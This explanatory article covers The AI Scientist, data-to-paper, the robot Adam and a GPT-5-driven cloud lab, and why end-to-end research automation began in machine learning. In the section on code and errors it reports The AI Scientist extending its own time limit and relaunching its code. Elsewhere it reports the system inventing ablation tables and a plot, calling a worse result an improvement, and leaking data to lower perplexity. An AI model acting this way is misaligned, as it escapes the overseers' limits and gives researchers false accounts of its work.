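# Why the first end-to-end AI scientist systems worked on machine learning

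## What is an end-to-end AI scientist system, and in what sense did machine learning come first?

An end-to-end AI scientist system is software that uses language models to propose a research question, run the experiments, analyse the results and write the paper. The best-known early example is The AI Scientist, which researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia released in August 2024. It did research on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, so it was studying the kind of technology it runs on. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) presented it as the first end-to-end system for machine learning research and put the cost at under $15 per paper.

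A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. This probability is written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where xₜ is the token at position t, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behavior. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models trained on enough text can write working computer code this way, and every end-to-end AI scientist system depends on that ability.

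Training sets the parameters. The program makes predictions on example data, an algorithm measures how wrong they are and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many times. In a typical machine learning experiment, the researcher changes one thing, such as the learning rule, then trains the model and measures its error on held-out data (examples not used in training). A run can take only a few minutes, as in Lu and colleagues' example of training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare.

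On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a larger program that acts on that text. The program runs the code the model writes or looks up the papers it requests, then feeds the output or error message back to the model so it can try again. The AI Scientist relied on an existing coding agent, Aider. With the best models of the time, Aider could resolve 18.9% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a collection of real issues from software projects. Although that figure looks low now, Lu and colleagues wrote that this reliability, together with their own additions, made it possible to automate the whole machine learning research process for the first time.

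A scientist typically has an idea, checks the literature to see whether it is new, plans an experiment, runs it, analyses the data and writes a paper. Other researchers then judge whether the paper deserves publication, a step called peer review. In machine learning the prestigious venues are conferences, and most of them also host workshops, which are smaller meetings with a lower bar for acceptance. Real projects rarely go through these stages in order, since a failed experiment often sends the researcher back to the plan or the idea.

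### Three meanings of "end-to-end"

People use "end-to-end" to make three claims about a system: that the software covers every stage of research, that it needs no people, and that it produces sound science. One of these can be true of a system without the others.

Coverage is the easiest to establish, and The AI Scientist has it. The system generates ideas, searches the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes the manuscript. Its Automated Reviewer then scores the paper by conference guidelines. But whether a system is end-to-end also depends on where the research process is taken to start and finish. In the 2024 version, people supplied a broad research direction and a template, a small working program that the system edited to run its own experiments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that can write its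 own starting code, though a person still picks the subfield.

People can still be involved in the work of an end-to-end system. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of their system's papers to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Nobody altered the papers' ideas, code or text, but the team selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked whether the idea fitted the workshop's topic, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right.

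They argue that without this filtering the software would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. The software could indeed run unattended, but nobody can judge its average output from three papers that people had picked, and checking that the code really tests the idea is a good part of a researcher's job.

As for soundness, one of the three papers did well with its reviewers, who gave it 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it, as they had planned from the start to do with any AI-generated paper, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.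 The common faults they list are underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, weak methodology and inaccurate citations.

A separate attempt had a similar success rate. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents that each handled a different part of the work from idea to paper. Their builders tried them on four machine learning ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper that passed both AI and human review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires an AI as primary author. Four ideas are a very small sample, but they show that a system can have a component for every stage and still fail in most of its attempts.

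*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, provides a scale that helps distinguish these claims. It runs from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where software completes ordinary research without them. The AI Scientist is at L2 because people still have to verify its work and decide whether to accept it, however many stages the software covers. An L3 system would have to produce credible results without people routinely checking each step, and the survey finds little robust evidence that any system does so yet.

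### What came before

Computers had been taking on parts of scientific reasoning for decades. DENDRAL, which Stanford researchers began in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules up and sorts the fragments by mass. Its builders call it the first application of AI to a problem of scientific reasoning (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993, *DENDRAL*). The Automated Mathematician followed in the mid-1970s and explored mathematical concepts using 250 rules of thumb. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that in an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers. Adam, a robotic laboratory for yeast genetics, went into service at the end of 2005, and its builders published its discoveries in 2009. Coscientist, an agent that connected language models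 to search, code and automated experiments in chemistry, followed in 2023. The AI Scientist appeared in August 2024, and Lu, Lu and colleagues published the work in *Nature* on 26 March 2026. From 2025 on, agent systems such as Robin took up biology.

Unlike DENDRAL and the Automated Mathematician, Adam ran laboratory experiments. It worked in a closed loop, the term *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) uses for a cycle in which the computer learns from its results and uses them in the next round of experiments. Adam formed 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes are responsible for particular enzymes, tested them with its own robots and confirmed 12. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that cycles of simple experiments needed no human intellectual intervention once the equipment and software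 were in place, though a technician topped up the supplies and took away the waste.

Adam, a biology robot, arguably did research without people fifteen years before The AI Scientist, but it did not write a paper. It recorded more than 10,000 units of research in formal logic, and King and colleagues wrote the journal article themselves, describing it as "simply the human-friendly summary" of that record.

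Adam was one of several such systems. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* includes a 2021 system that optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings. Another, from 2022, optimised the process by which cultured cells develop into a type of retinal cell. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) treat current AI systems as building on this earlier automation and robotics.

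### The paper-writing system that came earlier

The data-to-paper system is harder to reconcile with the claim that machine learning came first. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) described it in April 2024, four months before The AI Scientist. Given a dataset and a description of it, the system returns a complete research paper. In autopilot mode, it chose its own hypotheses, wrote and debugged the analysis code, searched the literature and wrote the text, all in about an hour.

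Ifargan and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets, neither about machine learning. One contained 253,680 responses to an American health survey, and the other contained Twitter interactions among members of the US Congress. The system wrote five papers on each. The team checked all ten by hand and found that eight had correct analyses with only minor wording problems, and two had fundamental mistakes.

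The system did worse on harder goals. The team gave it the aim of a published study that had built several machine learning models to predict how deep to place a breathing tube in a child, and the system failed in 90% of runs. When the team asked for fewer models, the error rate dropped to between 10% and 20%. Even on the harder version, two or three one-sentence comments from a person per run were enough to get accurate papers.

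Lu and colleagues cite data-to-paper only in passing and understate what it does, listing it among tools that speed up individual parts of research, such as writing manuscripts. By 2026, Yamada and colleagues had classified it more fairly as a system that looks for new findings in existing data.

This second description marks a real difference. In the journal version of their paper, Ifargan and colleagues write that they deliberately limited their system to testing hypotheses on existing, annotated data. It could not collect new measurements, and they say it could not pursue follow-up questions either. The AI Scientist could do both, since it used the results of one experiment to plan the next.

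### A narrow first

Machine learning was therefore first in the narrow sense that it was the first subject of language-model pipelines that went from an idea to a finished manuscript and ran the experiments themselves. This definition excludes Adam, an earlier system that ran its own experiments, because it wrote no papers. It also excludes data-to-paper, which wrote papers earlier but ran no experiments. Requiring a manuscript heavily favours recent systems, because language models are good at writing fluent prose and the software of 2009 could not produce it. If the measure were new findings about the world instead of papers, yeast genetics would be well ahead.

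Four systems from 2025 also worked on machine learning or neighbouring parts of AI: Agent Laboratory, AI-Researcher, CodeScientist and DeepScientist. *AutoResearch AI* puts them in the same class as The AI Scientist, that of pipelines that connect many stages of research while people verify the results. As of March 2026, The AI Scientist could still do research only in computer science, according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), although its creators believed the same technology should work in other fields.

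The usual explanation for why machine learning came first has three parts. Machine learning experiments can be cheap, because a small training run takes minutes on a computer and uses up no materials. The experiments are programs, so an agent that can write and run code can carry them out without a laboratory. The outcome is often an automatic metric, such as the error on held-out data, which software can compute and compare without human judgement.

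Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their approach could extend to almost any other discipline, including biology and physics, given "an adequate way of automatically executing experiments".

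## How did The AI Scientist turn an idea into a machine learning paper?

People gave the 2024 version of The AI Scientist a template folder. It held a short program that already ran a complete small experiment, the results of the program's first run, a plotting script and a blank conference paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in machine learning.

Yamada and colleagues print one of these programs in full. It is a single Python file that trains a small model on four datasets and saves four numbers for each: the training time, the error, the sampling time, and a measure of how closely the samples match the data. Before the system proposed anything, a person had chosen the data, the starting model and the numbers that would count as a result. The instructions also fixed the command that launched the program, and every change had to work with it.

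### Ideas and the novelty check

To get an idea, the software sent a language model the template's code and a list of all the ideas so far, with the instruction to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student". The model returned one new idea as a short record with a title, a plan naming the parts of the code to change, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. After up to three rounds of revision, the software added the idea to the list for the next request.

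Lu and colleagues took this scheme from evolutionary computation, in which a program improves a population of candidate solutions by changing them at random and keeping the good ones. Here the language model makes the changes. Each run began with one or two ideas written by people, and the system added about 50. In one run the human idea was to vary the batch size, the number of examples a model processes between updates to its parameters. The system then proposed varying the size of the model, comparing two training algorithms, skewing the training data towards small numbers and adding noise to the inputs. These suggestions are sensible but unsurprising, and Lu and colleagues found that different runs, and even different language models, often produced very similar ideas.

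The archive is designed to also include the review scores of finished papers, so that later ideas can build on earlier successes. In the reported experiments, the team instead generated all the ideas first so that many projects could run at once, and saw no drop in the average review score. The system therefore learned from results within a project, but finished papers did not influence later ideas.

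For the novelty check, the model could search Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, up to ten times. Each search returned the ten best matches with their abstracts, and the model then labeled the idea as novel or not. Few ideas failed the check. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the Anthropic model that wrote the best papers, 146 of 154 ideas passed. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all 51 of its own ideas on one template.

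Each model judged its own proposals, so these numbers are weak evidence of how new the ideas were. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system can write a whole paper without noticing that someone has already explored the idea. But they also report one case in which a human team published a very similar idea in a physics journal after the system had worked on it, and executed it better.

### Code, errors and repairs

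The coding agent Aider then received the idea and the template's original results, and planned up to five runs. For each run, Aider edited the program, and the surrounding software executed it and returned the new results to Aider. Aider wrote notes on them in the style of a laboratory journal and decided what to try next. Like the yeast robot Adam, the system worked in a closed loop, but each cycle produced a file of numbers instead of a plate of cells.

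If the program crashed or ran for more than two hours, Aider received the error message and tried to repair the code, up to four times per run. After the last run, Aider edited the plotting script and described every figure in words, because the 2024 system could not process images.

Lu and colleagues let The AI Scientist rewrite and run its own experiments with few restrictions, which had side effects. In one run, the new code kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. Another run saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up the code. The same freedom was useful when the team forgot to create an output folder in one template. Every run that produced a paper had found and fixed the mistake.

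### Writing and review

Aider filled in the blank paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, using the notes and figures. The team instructed it in the prompt to report only results that the experiments had produced. They insisted on this because the system had sometimes invented an entire table of ablation studies when it had run none. An early prompt had required these studies, which remove one component at a time to see how much each contributes.

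The AI Scientist then ran up to 20 literature searches to find related work and fill in citations. It made another pass to cut repetition, compiled the document, and sent typesetting errors back to Aider for up to five rounds of correction.

The Automated Reviewer read the text of the finished paper. In 2024 it ran on GPT-4o and followed the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. It wrote five reviews and merged them into one. It also marked the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gave it an overall score, and decided whether to accept or reject it. Lu and colleagues reported that its accuracy was close to that of human reviewers.

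### The three templates

Lu and colleagues wrote templates for three subjects, all of them small.

The diffusion template concerns models that generate data by removing noise. Image generators often work this way, but here each data point is only a pair of coordinates, and the points together form a circle, a line, two crescents or a dinosaur. During training, the program takes a real point x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

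xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ shrinks as the step t increases, so later steps contain more noise. The network predicts ε from xₜ and t, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate new points, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove it over 100 steps.

The program then compares 10,000 generated points with the real ones by estimating the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

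D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] dx

Here p is the density of the real points and q is the density of the generated ones. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly, and lower is better. Lu and colleagues thought low-dimensional diffusion was a promising subject because researchers have studied it much less than image generation.

The language template trains a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare and in two standard text collections. A common measure of success is perplexity:

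perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

T is the length of the text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely characters. People have already optimised this task heavily, so real improvements are hard to find. Some of the system's ideas lowered perplexity by cheating, with code that leaked information about later characters into the prediction. One paper that Lu and colleagues singled out described adding a "style adapter" to every layer of the network, which got strong results. They suspected the adapter worked simply because it made the network larger, and the style labels used in training appeared to be random.

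The remaining template is about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer unseen ones correctly. The template trains a small transformer on arithmetic with remainders, such as (a + b) mod p, and counts the training steps until the transformer answers every unseen problem correctly. This suits questions about when and why something happens better than the other two templates do. One of the resulting papers compared ways of setting a network's initial parameters and found two that consistently led to earlier grokking than the default. Another had an interesting idea about compression but included an invented plot and had no related-work section.

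### One run from start to finish

The paper that Lu and colleagues examine most closely came from the diffusion template. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" in the sixth round of ideas and gave it 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. A diffusion model has to capture both the overall shape of the data and its fine detail. The plan was to give each its own branch of the network and to let the balance between them change as the noise disappears:

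prediction = w₁(t) · G(x, t) + w₂(t) · L(Ux, t), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The global branch G receives the original point x. The upscaling layer U enlarges x, and the local branch L receives the enlarged version. A small additional network computes the weights w₁ and w₂ from the step t.

Aider wrote this as working code. When early results were disappointing, it revised the network that computes the weights. It also changed the program to record those weights so that it could plot how they shift during denoising, although the template didn't require this.

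On the dinosaur, the KL divergence fell from 0.989 to 0.862, an improvement of 12.8%. On the crescents, it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is slightly worse, but the system called this a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues compared the paper's main table with the experiment logs and found that the numbers matched exactly, so the error was in how the paper described the result.

A more serious problem was that the upscaling layer turned the two coordinates into four numbers, but the code passed only the first two to the local branch. The branch that was supposed to handle fine detail therefore never received an enlarged input, and the gain on the dinosaur must have had another cause. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network had become a mixture of experts, a design that combines the outputs of several sub-networks using learned weights. The second branch also made the network larger than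 the original, and they list the failure to control for size among the system's general faults.

Other mistakes were easier to spot. The system wrote that it had used Nvidia V100 chips, but the experiments had run on newer H100s, and it had no information about the hardware. It also guessed the version of its main software library. The 11-page paper cited only nine works and referred to one result as "Run 2", a label left over from the logs.

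The Automated Reviewer gave the paper an overall score of 5 and recommended rejection. Its review listed the simple datasets and extra computation as weaknesses and requested more detail about the upscaling, but did not identify the fault. Finding the fault took someone who knew the field and read the code. Lu and colleagues compared The AI Scientist to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but cannot always explain why it worked.

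### How many ideas became papers

With Claude Sonnet 3.5, The AI Scientist turned 83 of 154 ideas into complete papers. The mean scores below come from the Automated Reviewer. The last column gives the scores that Yamada and colleagues report from a newer version of that reviewer, for nearly the same number of papers (37, 19 and 25).

| Template | Ideas | Judged novel | Completed papers | Mean score, 2024 | Mean score, newer reviewer |
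|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 | 2.97 |
| Small language models | 52 | 50 | 20 | 4.05 | 2.89 |
| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 3.44 | 3.4 |

Papers that NeurIPS accepts score around 6 on this scale. The best diffusion paper reached 6 in 2024, but the newer reviewer gave no paper from Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 5.

For this model, nearly all the losses came at the experiment stage, and every idea whose experiments ran successfully became a paper. GPT-4o had trouble with both experiments and writing. 69 of its ideas got through their experiments, but only 45 became papers, largely because it struggled to write valid LaTeX. DeepSeek Coder, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, finished 90 papers, more than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they scored lower than Claude's on all three templates.

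### The version without a template

In 2025 the team built a version that writes its own starting code. It first writes a proposal resembling a paper's abstract, and searches the literature while doing so instead of afterwards. It can also load datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, but people still have to download and describe any data not hosted there.

The main change is in how the system experiments. The 2024 version followed a single line of up to five runs, so a poor early choice affected everything after it. The newer one searches a tree in which each node is one attempt, with its own plan, program, results and figures. In the cycle Yamada and colleagues describe, a model writes the plan and the code, and the software runs the code. If the program crashes, the node counts as buggy. Otherwise, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a missing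 legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy. The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel, repairing buggy ones and improving working ones. A language model chooses among the working nodes based on their scores, training behaviour and plot quality.

The search has four stages, each with its own tree:

1. A preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic version of the experiment runs.
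2. Tuning of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that training itself does not adjust. This ends when training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. The main research plan, which continues until the computing budget runs out.
4. Ablation studies, which also continue until the budget runs out.

At the end of a stage, a language model selects the most promising node, and the next tree starts from it. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random starting values, so that the system can report an average and a spread rather than a single result that could be due to chance.

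In one published example, The AI Scientist went through much the same steps as a machine learning researcher would. It began with the problem of shortcuts, where a model learns an easy but misleading cue. The system coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour hinted at the answer, then tested whether slowing down part of the learning would make the model rely less on colour. In later nodes, it fixed a crash during training, balanced the groups in the data, tuned the strength of the method and tried it on photographs of birds. Its ablations varied settings such as the length of the warm-up period.

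### The workshop test

The team tested this version on human reviewers by submitting three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning, including methods that had failed, so negative results were welcome. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

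People chose what to submit, and the supplement by Yamada and colleagues shows how much they had to choose from.

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise (same pool of ideas) | 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

In each row, people kept one idea, one experiment and one write-up. For the pest paper, they also chose real-world datasets and rewrote the prompt to steer the system towards practical subjects. Yamada and colleagues say elsewhere that the system lacks "taste", the sense of which results and directions are worth pursuing. By making these choices, people supplied some of that judgement in this test.

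Reviewers scored only one paper above the threshold, the one on compositional regularization. It concerned compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as an unseen arithmetic expression made of known numbers and operators. The system used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary called the hidden state. The hypothesis was that the network would generalize better if training penalized large differences between the representations of successive items. The penalty did not improve generalization, and it sometimes made results worse.

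The team inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets at random without checking for duplicates. This is a serious flaw in a study of generalization, since the network had already seen more than half the test problems. The paper's description of the penalty could also mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the hidden state, when the code applied it to the input representations. One reviewer, who recommended acceptance, summarised the method as acting on the hidden state, and so assessed a somewhat different experiment from the one the system had run. Another reviewer chose the confidence rating for people who have quite likely misunderstood central parts of a paper.

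Peer reviewers often judge a paper without examining its code, which limits what their scores can show. The reviewers found this paper interesting and clear enough for a workshop, but they did not establish that its experiment was sound.

The paper also did not go through the final step of review, the meta-review, in which the organisers could still have rejected it. They did not write one because the paper was going to be withdrawn. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges this, despite its title.

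### Why the team chose machine learning

Yamada and colleagues wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that they focused on machine learning because its experiments "typically occur entirely on the computer". In 2024, Lu and colleagues had likewise described their system as good at ideas that it could implement in code. For biology, chemistry and materials science, they suggested using cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that researchers specify remotely. Yamada and colleagues also suggested that people could run the experiments and return the data to the software.

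Simulations in physics, chemistry and economics also run entirely on a computer, so this reason alone does not set machine learning apart. Besides quick experiments with numerical results, the 2024 system needed a working program to modify, and such programs were already available in machine learning. Lu and colleagues adapted all three of their templates from small projects that other researchers had posted online.

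## How much faster and cheaper was a machine learning experiment than a laboratory one?

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist got the result of a training run within two hours. When OpenAI's GPT-5 directed a robotic biology laboratory in a similar loop, each round of experiments took about a month. The difference in price was much smaller, and the machine learning experiments were cheap largely because they were small.

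### The price of a paper

Lu and colleagues ran their system in batches of about 50 ideas. Each batch took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about 1.9 processor-hours per idea. If every idea had used all five of its permitted training runs, each run would have taken about 23 minutes of processor time on average, including the time spent writing and repairing code.

With Claude Sonnet 3.5, a batch cost about $250 on each of the three templates. Lu and colleagues write that most of this went on language model fees and that the computing cost of the experiments was negligible. Their other figures suggest that they left out processor time altogether. A batch with the cheaper model DeepSeek Coder cost about $10 in total, or 10 cents per H100-hour, which is too little to rent an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the lowest price for one-year contracts at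 $1.70 an hour, in October 2025.

The rental price was higher a year later. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. At $2.74, the 96 processor-hours cost $263, slightly more than the language model. The last column below adds this $263 to the $250 to estimate what repeating the work would cost now.

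| Template | Finished papers | Reported cost per paper | Cost per paper with processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional diffusion | 38 | $6.58 | $13.50 |
| Small language models | 20 | $12.50 | $25.65 |
| Grokking | 25 | $10.00 | $20.52 |

Costs differ between templates because of the failures, since abandoned ideas cost money too. Including processor time raises two of the three templates above the advertised $15 per paper. The experiments did not keep the H100s busy, and Lu and colleagues expected cheaper processors to take about as long, so the cost could be lower. None of these figures includes pay for the people who wrote the templates and checked the results.

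Of the 154 ideas, 71 never became papers, but these failures hardly mattered because each idea cost about $10, including processor time. The short batches also let the developers change the software one evening and see the effect on 50 new ideas the next morning.

The later version without a template was slower. Yamada and colleagues limited each experiment to one hour, but the whole process from idea to paper took several hours, and sometimes more than 15.

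### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a biology project that also ran in a closed loop. GPT-5 designed the experiments, and robots carried them out at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston. People chose the goal and wrote the paper, so this was not an end-to-end AI scientist system.

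The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique produces proteins in a liquid mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture contains lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria, including their protein-making machinery), a DNA template that encodes the protein, and a long list of salts, sugars and other ingredients. Small changes to the recipe can have large and unexpected effects. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can estimate how much of it a mixture has produced from its brightness. GPT-5 had to minimise one number:

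cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

Each round went through the same steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote a data file specifying the mixtures for each plate.
2. A program checked that the laboratory could physically make them, for example that the volumes fitted and the ingredients were in stock.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the file into instructions for the robots, using protocols that its staff had written.
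4. The robots dispensed the ingredients, kept the plates at 30°C and measured their brightness.
5. The results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes on its hypotheses and designed the next plates.

A plate has 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres of mixture. GPT-5 could test 78 mixtures per plate with four copies of each, filling 312 wells. The other wells were for controls and samples with known amounts of protein. Plates usually incubated for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy.

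The project went through six rounds in six months:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 designed mixtures without any earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA template and lysate; internet access, analysis tools and more detailed data |
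| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide written by human experts for choosing among designs |

The published totals differ. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in their results, although the rounds add up to 28,008. Their discussion gives 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. Neither text explains the difference. The calculations below use 29,527.

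### What the 40% saving consists of

The headline result is a 40% fall in the cost of protein, from $698 to $422 per gram. The $698 is the cost using the best mixture that another research group, Olsen and colleagues, had published in 2025, not the cost at which GPT-5 started. That mixture cost $1,676 per litre and produced about 2.4 grams of protein per litre. GPT-5's cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre, which at $422 per gram implies a cost of about $1,283 per litre. A litre therefore cost 23% less and yielded 27% more protein.

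The $422 figure comes from tests in which people made the winning mixture by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, the format Olsen and colleagues had used. The reaction probably gets more oxygen in those tubes than in the robots' 384-well plates, where the same mixture produced only 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth as much. The robots therefore ranked mixtures under conditions quite different from those of the final comparison.

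It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in round 3, just after Ginkgo's staff had switched to a new DNA template and improved the lysate, and GPT-5 had received new tools and Olsen and colleagues' paper, which contained the recipe it had to beat. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to these changes together. Before seeing that paper, GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients on which Olsen and colleagues' savings depended. But nobody ran the same rounds with a person or a simpler search program choosing the mixtures.

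The result also covers only one protein. The team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others and detected nine, six of which were plentiful enough to see in a standard gel test.

### Noise between copies

In the early plates, four copies of the same mixture produced different amounts of protein when they should have produced the same amount, and GPT-5's notes described this as a problem. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was above 40% on some plates. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical coefficient of variation then fell to 17%.

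Averaging over copies reduces the noise, but slowly:

uncertainty of the average = coefficient of variation ÷ √(number of copies)

If copies of a mixture vary by 40%, the average of four has an uncertainty of 20%. If they vary by 17%, the uncertainty is 8.5%. The difference between two mixtures is √2 times more uncertain, or about 12% in the second case, because both averages are uncertain. A mixture that is truly 10% better than another would then look worse in roughly one comparison out of five. Some of the best mixtures were noisier than this. One averaged 0.78 grams per litre over eight copies, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

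Machine learning experiments are noisy too, and The AI Scientist's language template trained its Shakespeare model three times from different random starting values. An extra repeat took minutes, whereas adding more copies in the laboratory after seeing the results meant preparing another plate and waiting at least another day.

### The work that people still did

Smith and colleagues describe human involvement in the experiments as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials, but their list of who did what is more detailed. Eight people handled the loading and the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Others prepared stock solutions, grew bacteria for the lysate and built the DNA template. Staff also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 proposed. It proposed so many that the team asked it to rank them, and the ones they could buy arrived in time for round 2 or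 3. OpenAI also says that improving the protocols and handling the ingredients required human oversight.

GPT-5 made few serious errors, with fundamentally flawed designs on only two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well received only two sugars, glucose and ribose. The checking program let the mixtures through because they were physically possible, so the team discovered the problem only after the robots had run the plate.

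### How many rounds time and money allow

Feedback time is the time from deciding on an experiment to having its result. Together with cost, it limits how often a researcher, human or artificial, can learn from one experiment before choosing the next:

N ≤ min(T/t, B/c)

The number of rounds, N, is limited by the smaller of T/t and B/c, where T is the time available, t the feedback time, B the budget and c the cost per round. The formula assumes that each round starts only after the previous one ends.

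Suppose a laboratory experiment takes six months (180 days) and costs $10,000, while each of The AI Scientist's training runs takes the full two hours allowed. Each run then costs about $6.50, made up of $5.48 for two processor-hours and about $1 for the language model.

In the GPT-5 project, feedback took 30 days on average. An average round used 80 plates, which together hold about 0.6 litres of mixture. The ingredients for that much mixture would cost roughly $1,000 at the price of Olsen and colleagues' recipe. The real cost of a round was higher, because this figure leaves out plates, robots and staff.

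Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists a public price of $199 for a smaller laboratory experiment that tests one protein under 24 cell-free conditions, with results within 11 days.

| Experiment | Feedback time | Cost per round | Rounds in 180 days | Rounds for $10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist training run | 2 hours | $6.50 | 2,160 | 1,538 | 1,538 |
| Ginkgo's 24-condition test | 11 days | $199 | 16 | 50 | 16 |
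| GPT-5 project, about 4,900 mixtures | 30 days | $1,000 (ingredients only) | 6 | 10 | 6 |

In machine learning, the money runs out before the time does. A customer with $10,000 to spend on Ginkgo's test runs out of time first, after 16 rounds that cost $3,184, with $6,816 left unspent. The limit is less clear for the GPT-5 project. At the test's price of about $8.30 per condition, an average round of the project would cost about $41,000, so $10,000 would not cover even one. Ginkgo presumably works more cheaply at that scale than its price for small orders suggests, but the true cost lies somewhere between the two figures. With enough money for six rounds, time becomes the limit again.

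Biology accounted for little of the delay, since a 20-hour incubation is about 3% of a 30-day round. The rest went on tasks such as processing the plates, fixing the stock solutions and finding new ingredients. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, so the team could speed up once the process had settled.

Even Ginkgo's standard service is far slower than the reaction itself: Ginkgo Cloud Lab quotes 6 to 11 days for the 24-condition test. Cell-free synthesis is fast by laboratory standards, which is one reason people use it. The company's tests in living *E. coli* bacteria take up to three weeks.

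### Thousands of mixtures at once

The laboratory made up for some of its slower speed by running many experiments in parallel. Over six months, it tested an average of 164 mixtures a day. The AI Scientist could complete at most 250 training runs in a 12-hour batch, or 500 a day if it ran continuously. By this count, the AI Scientist was only about three times as productive as the laboratory, although a training run and a protein mixture are not equivalent.

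Parallel testing works well for finding the best of many known recipes. It also suits noisy measurements, because patterns can show up across thousands of wells even when the result for any one mixture is uncertain. In round 5, for example, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 had not designed this as a controlled comparison, so other ingredients may explain part of the gap, but the result gave the team a lead to follow up.

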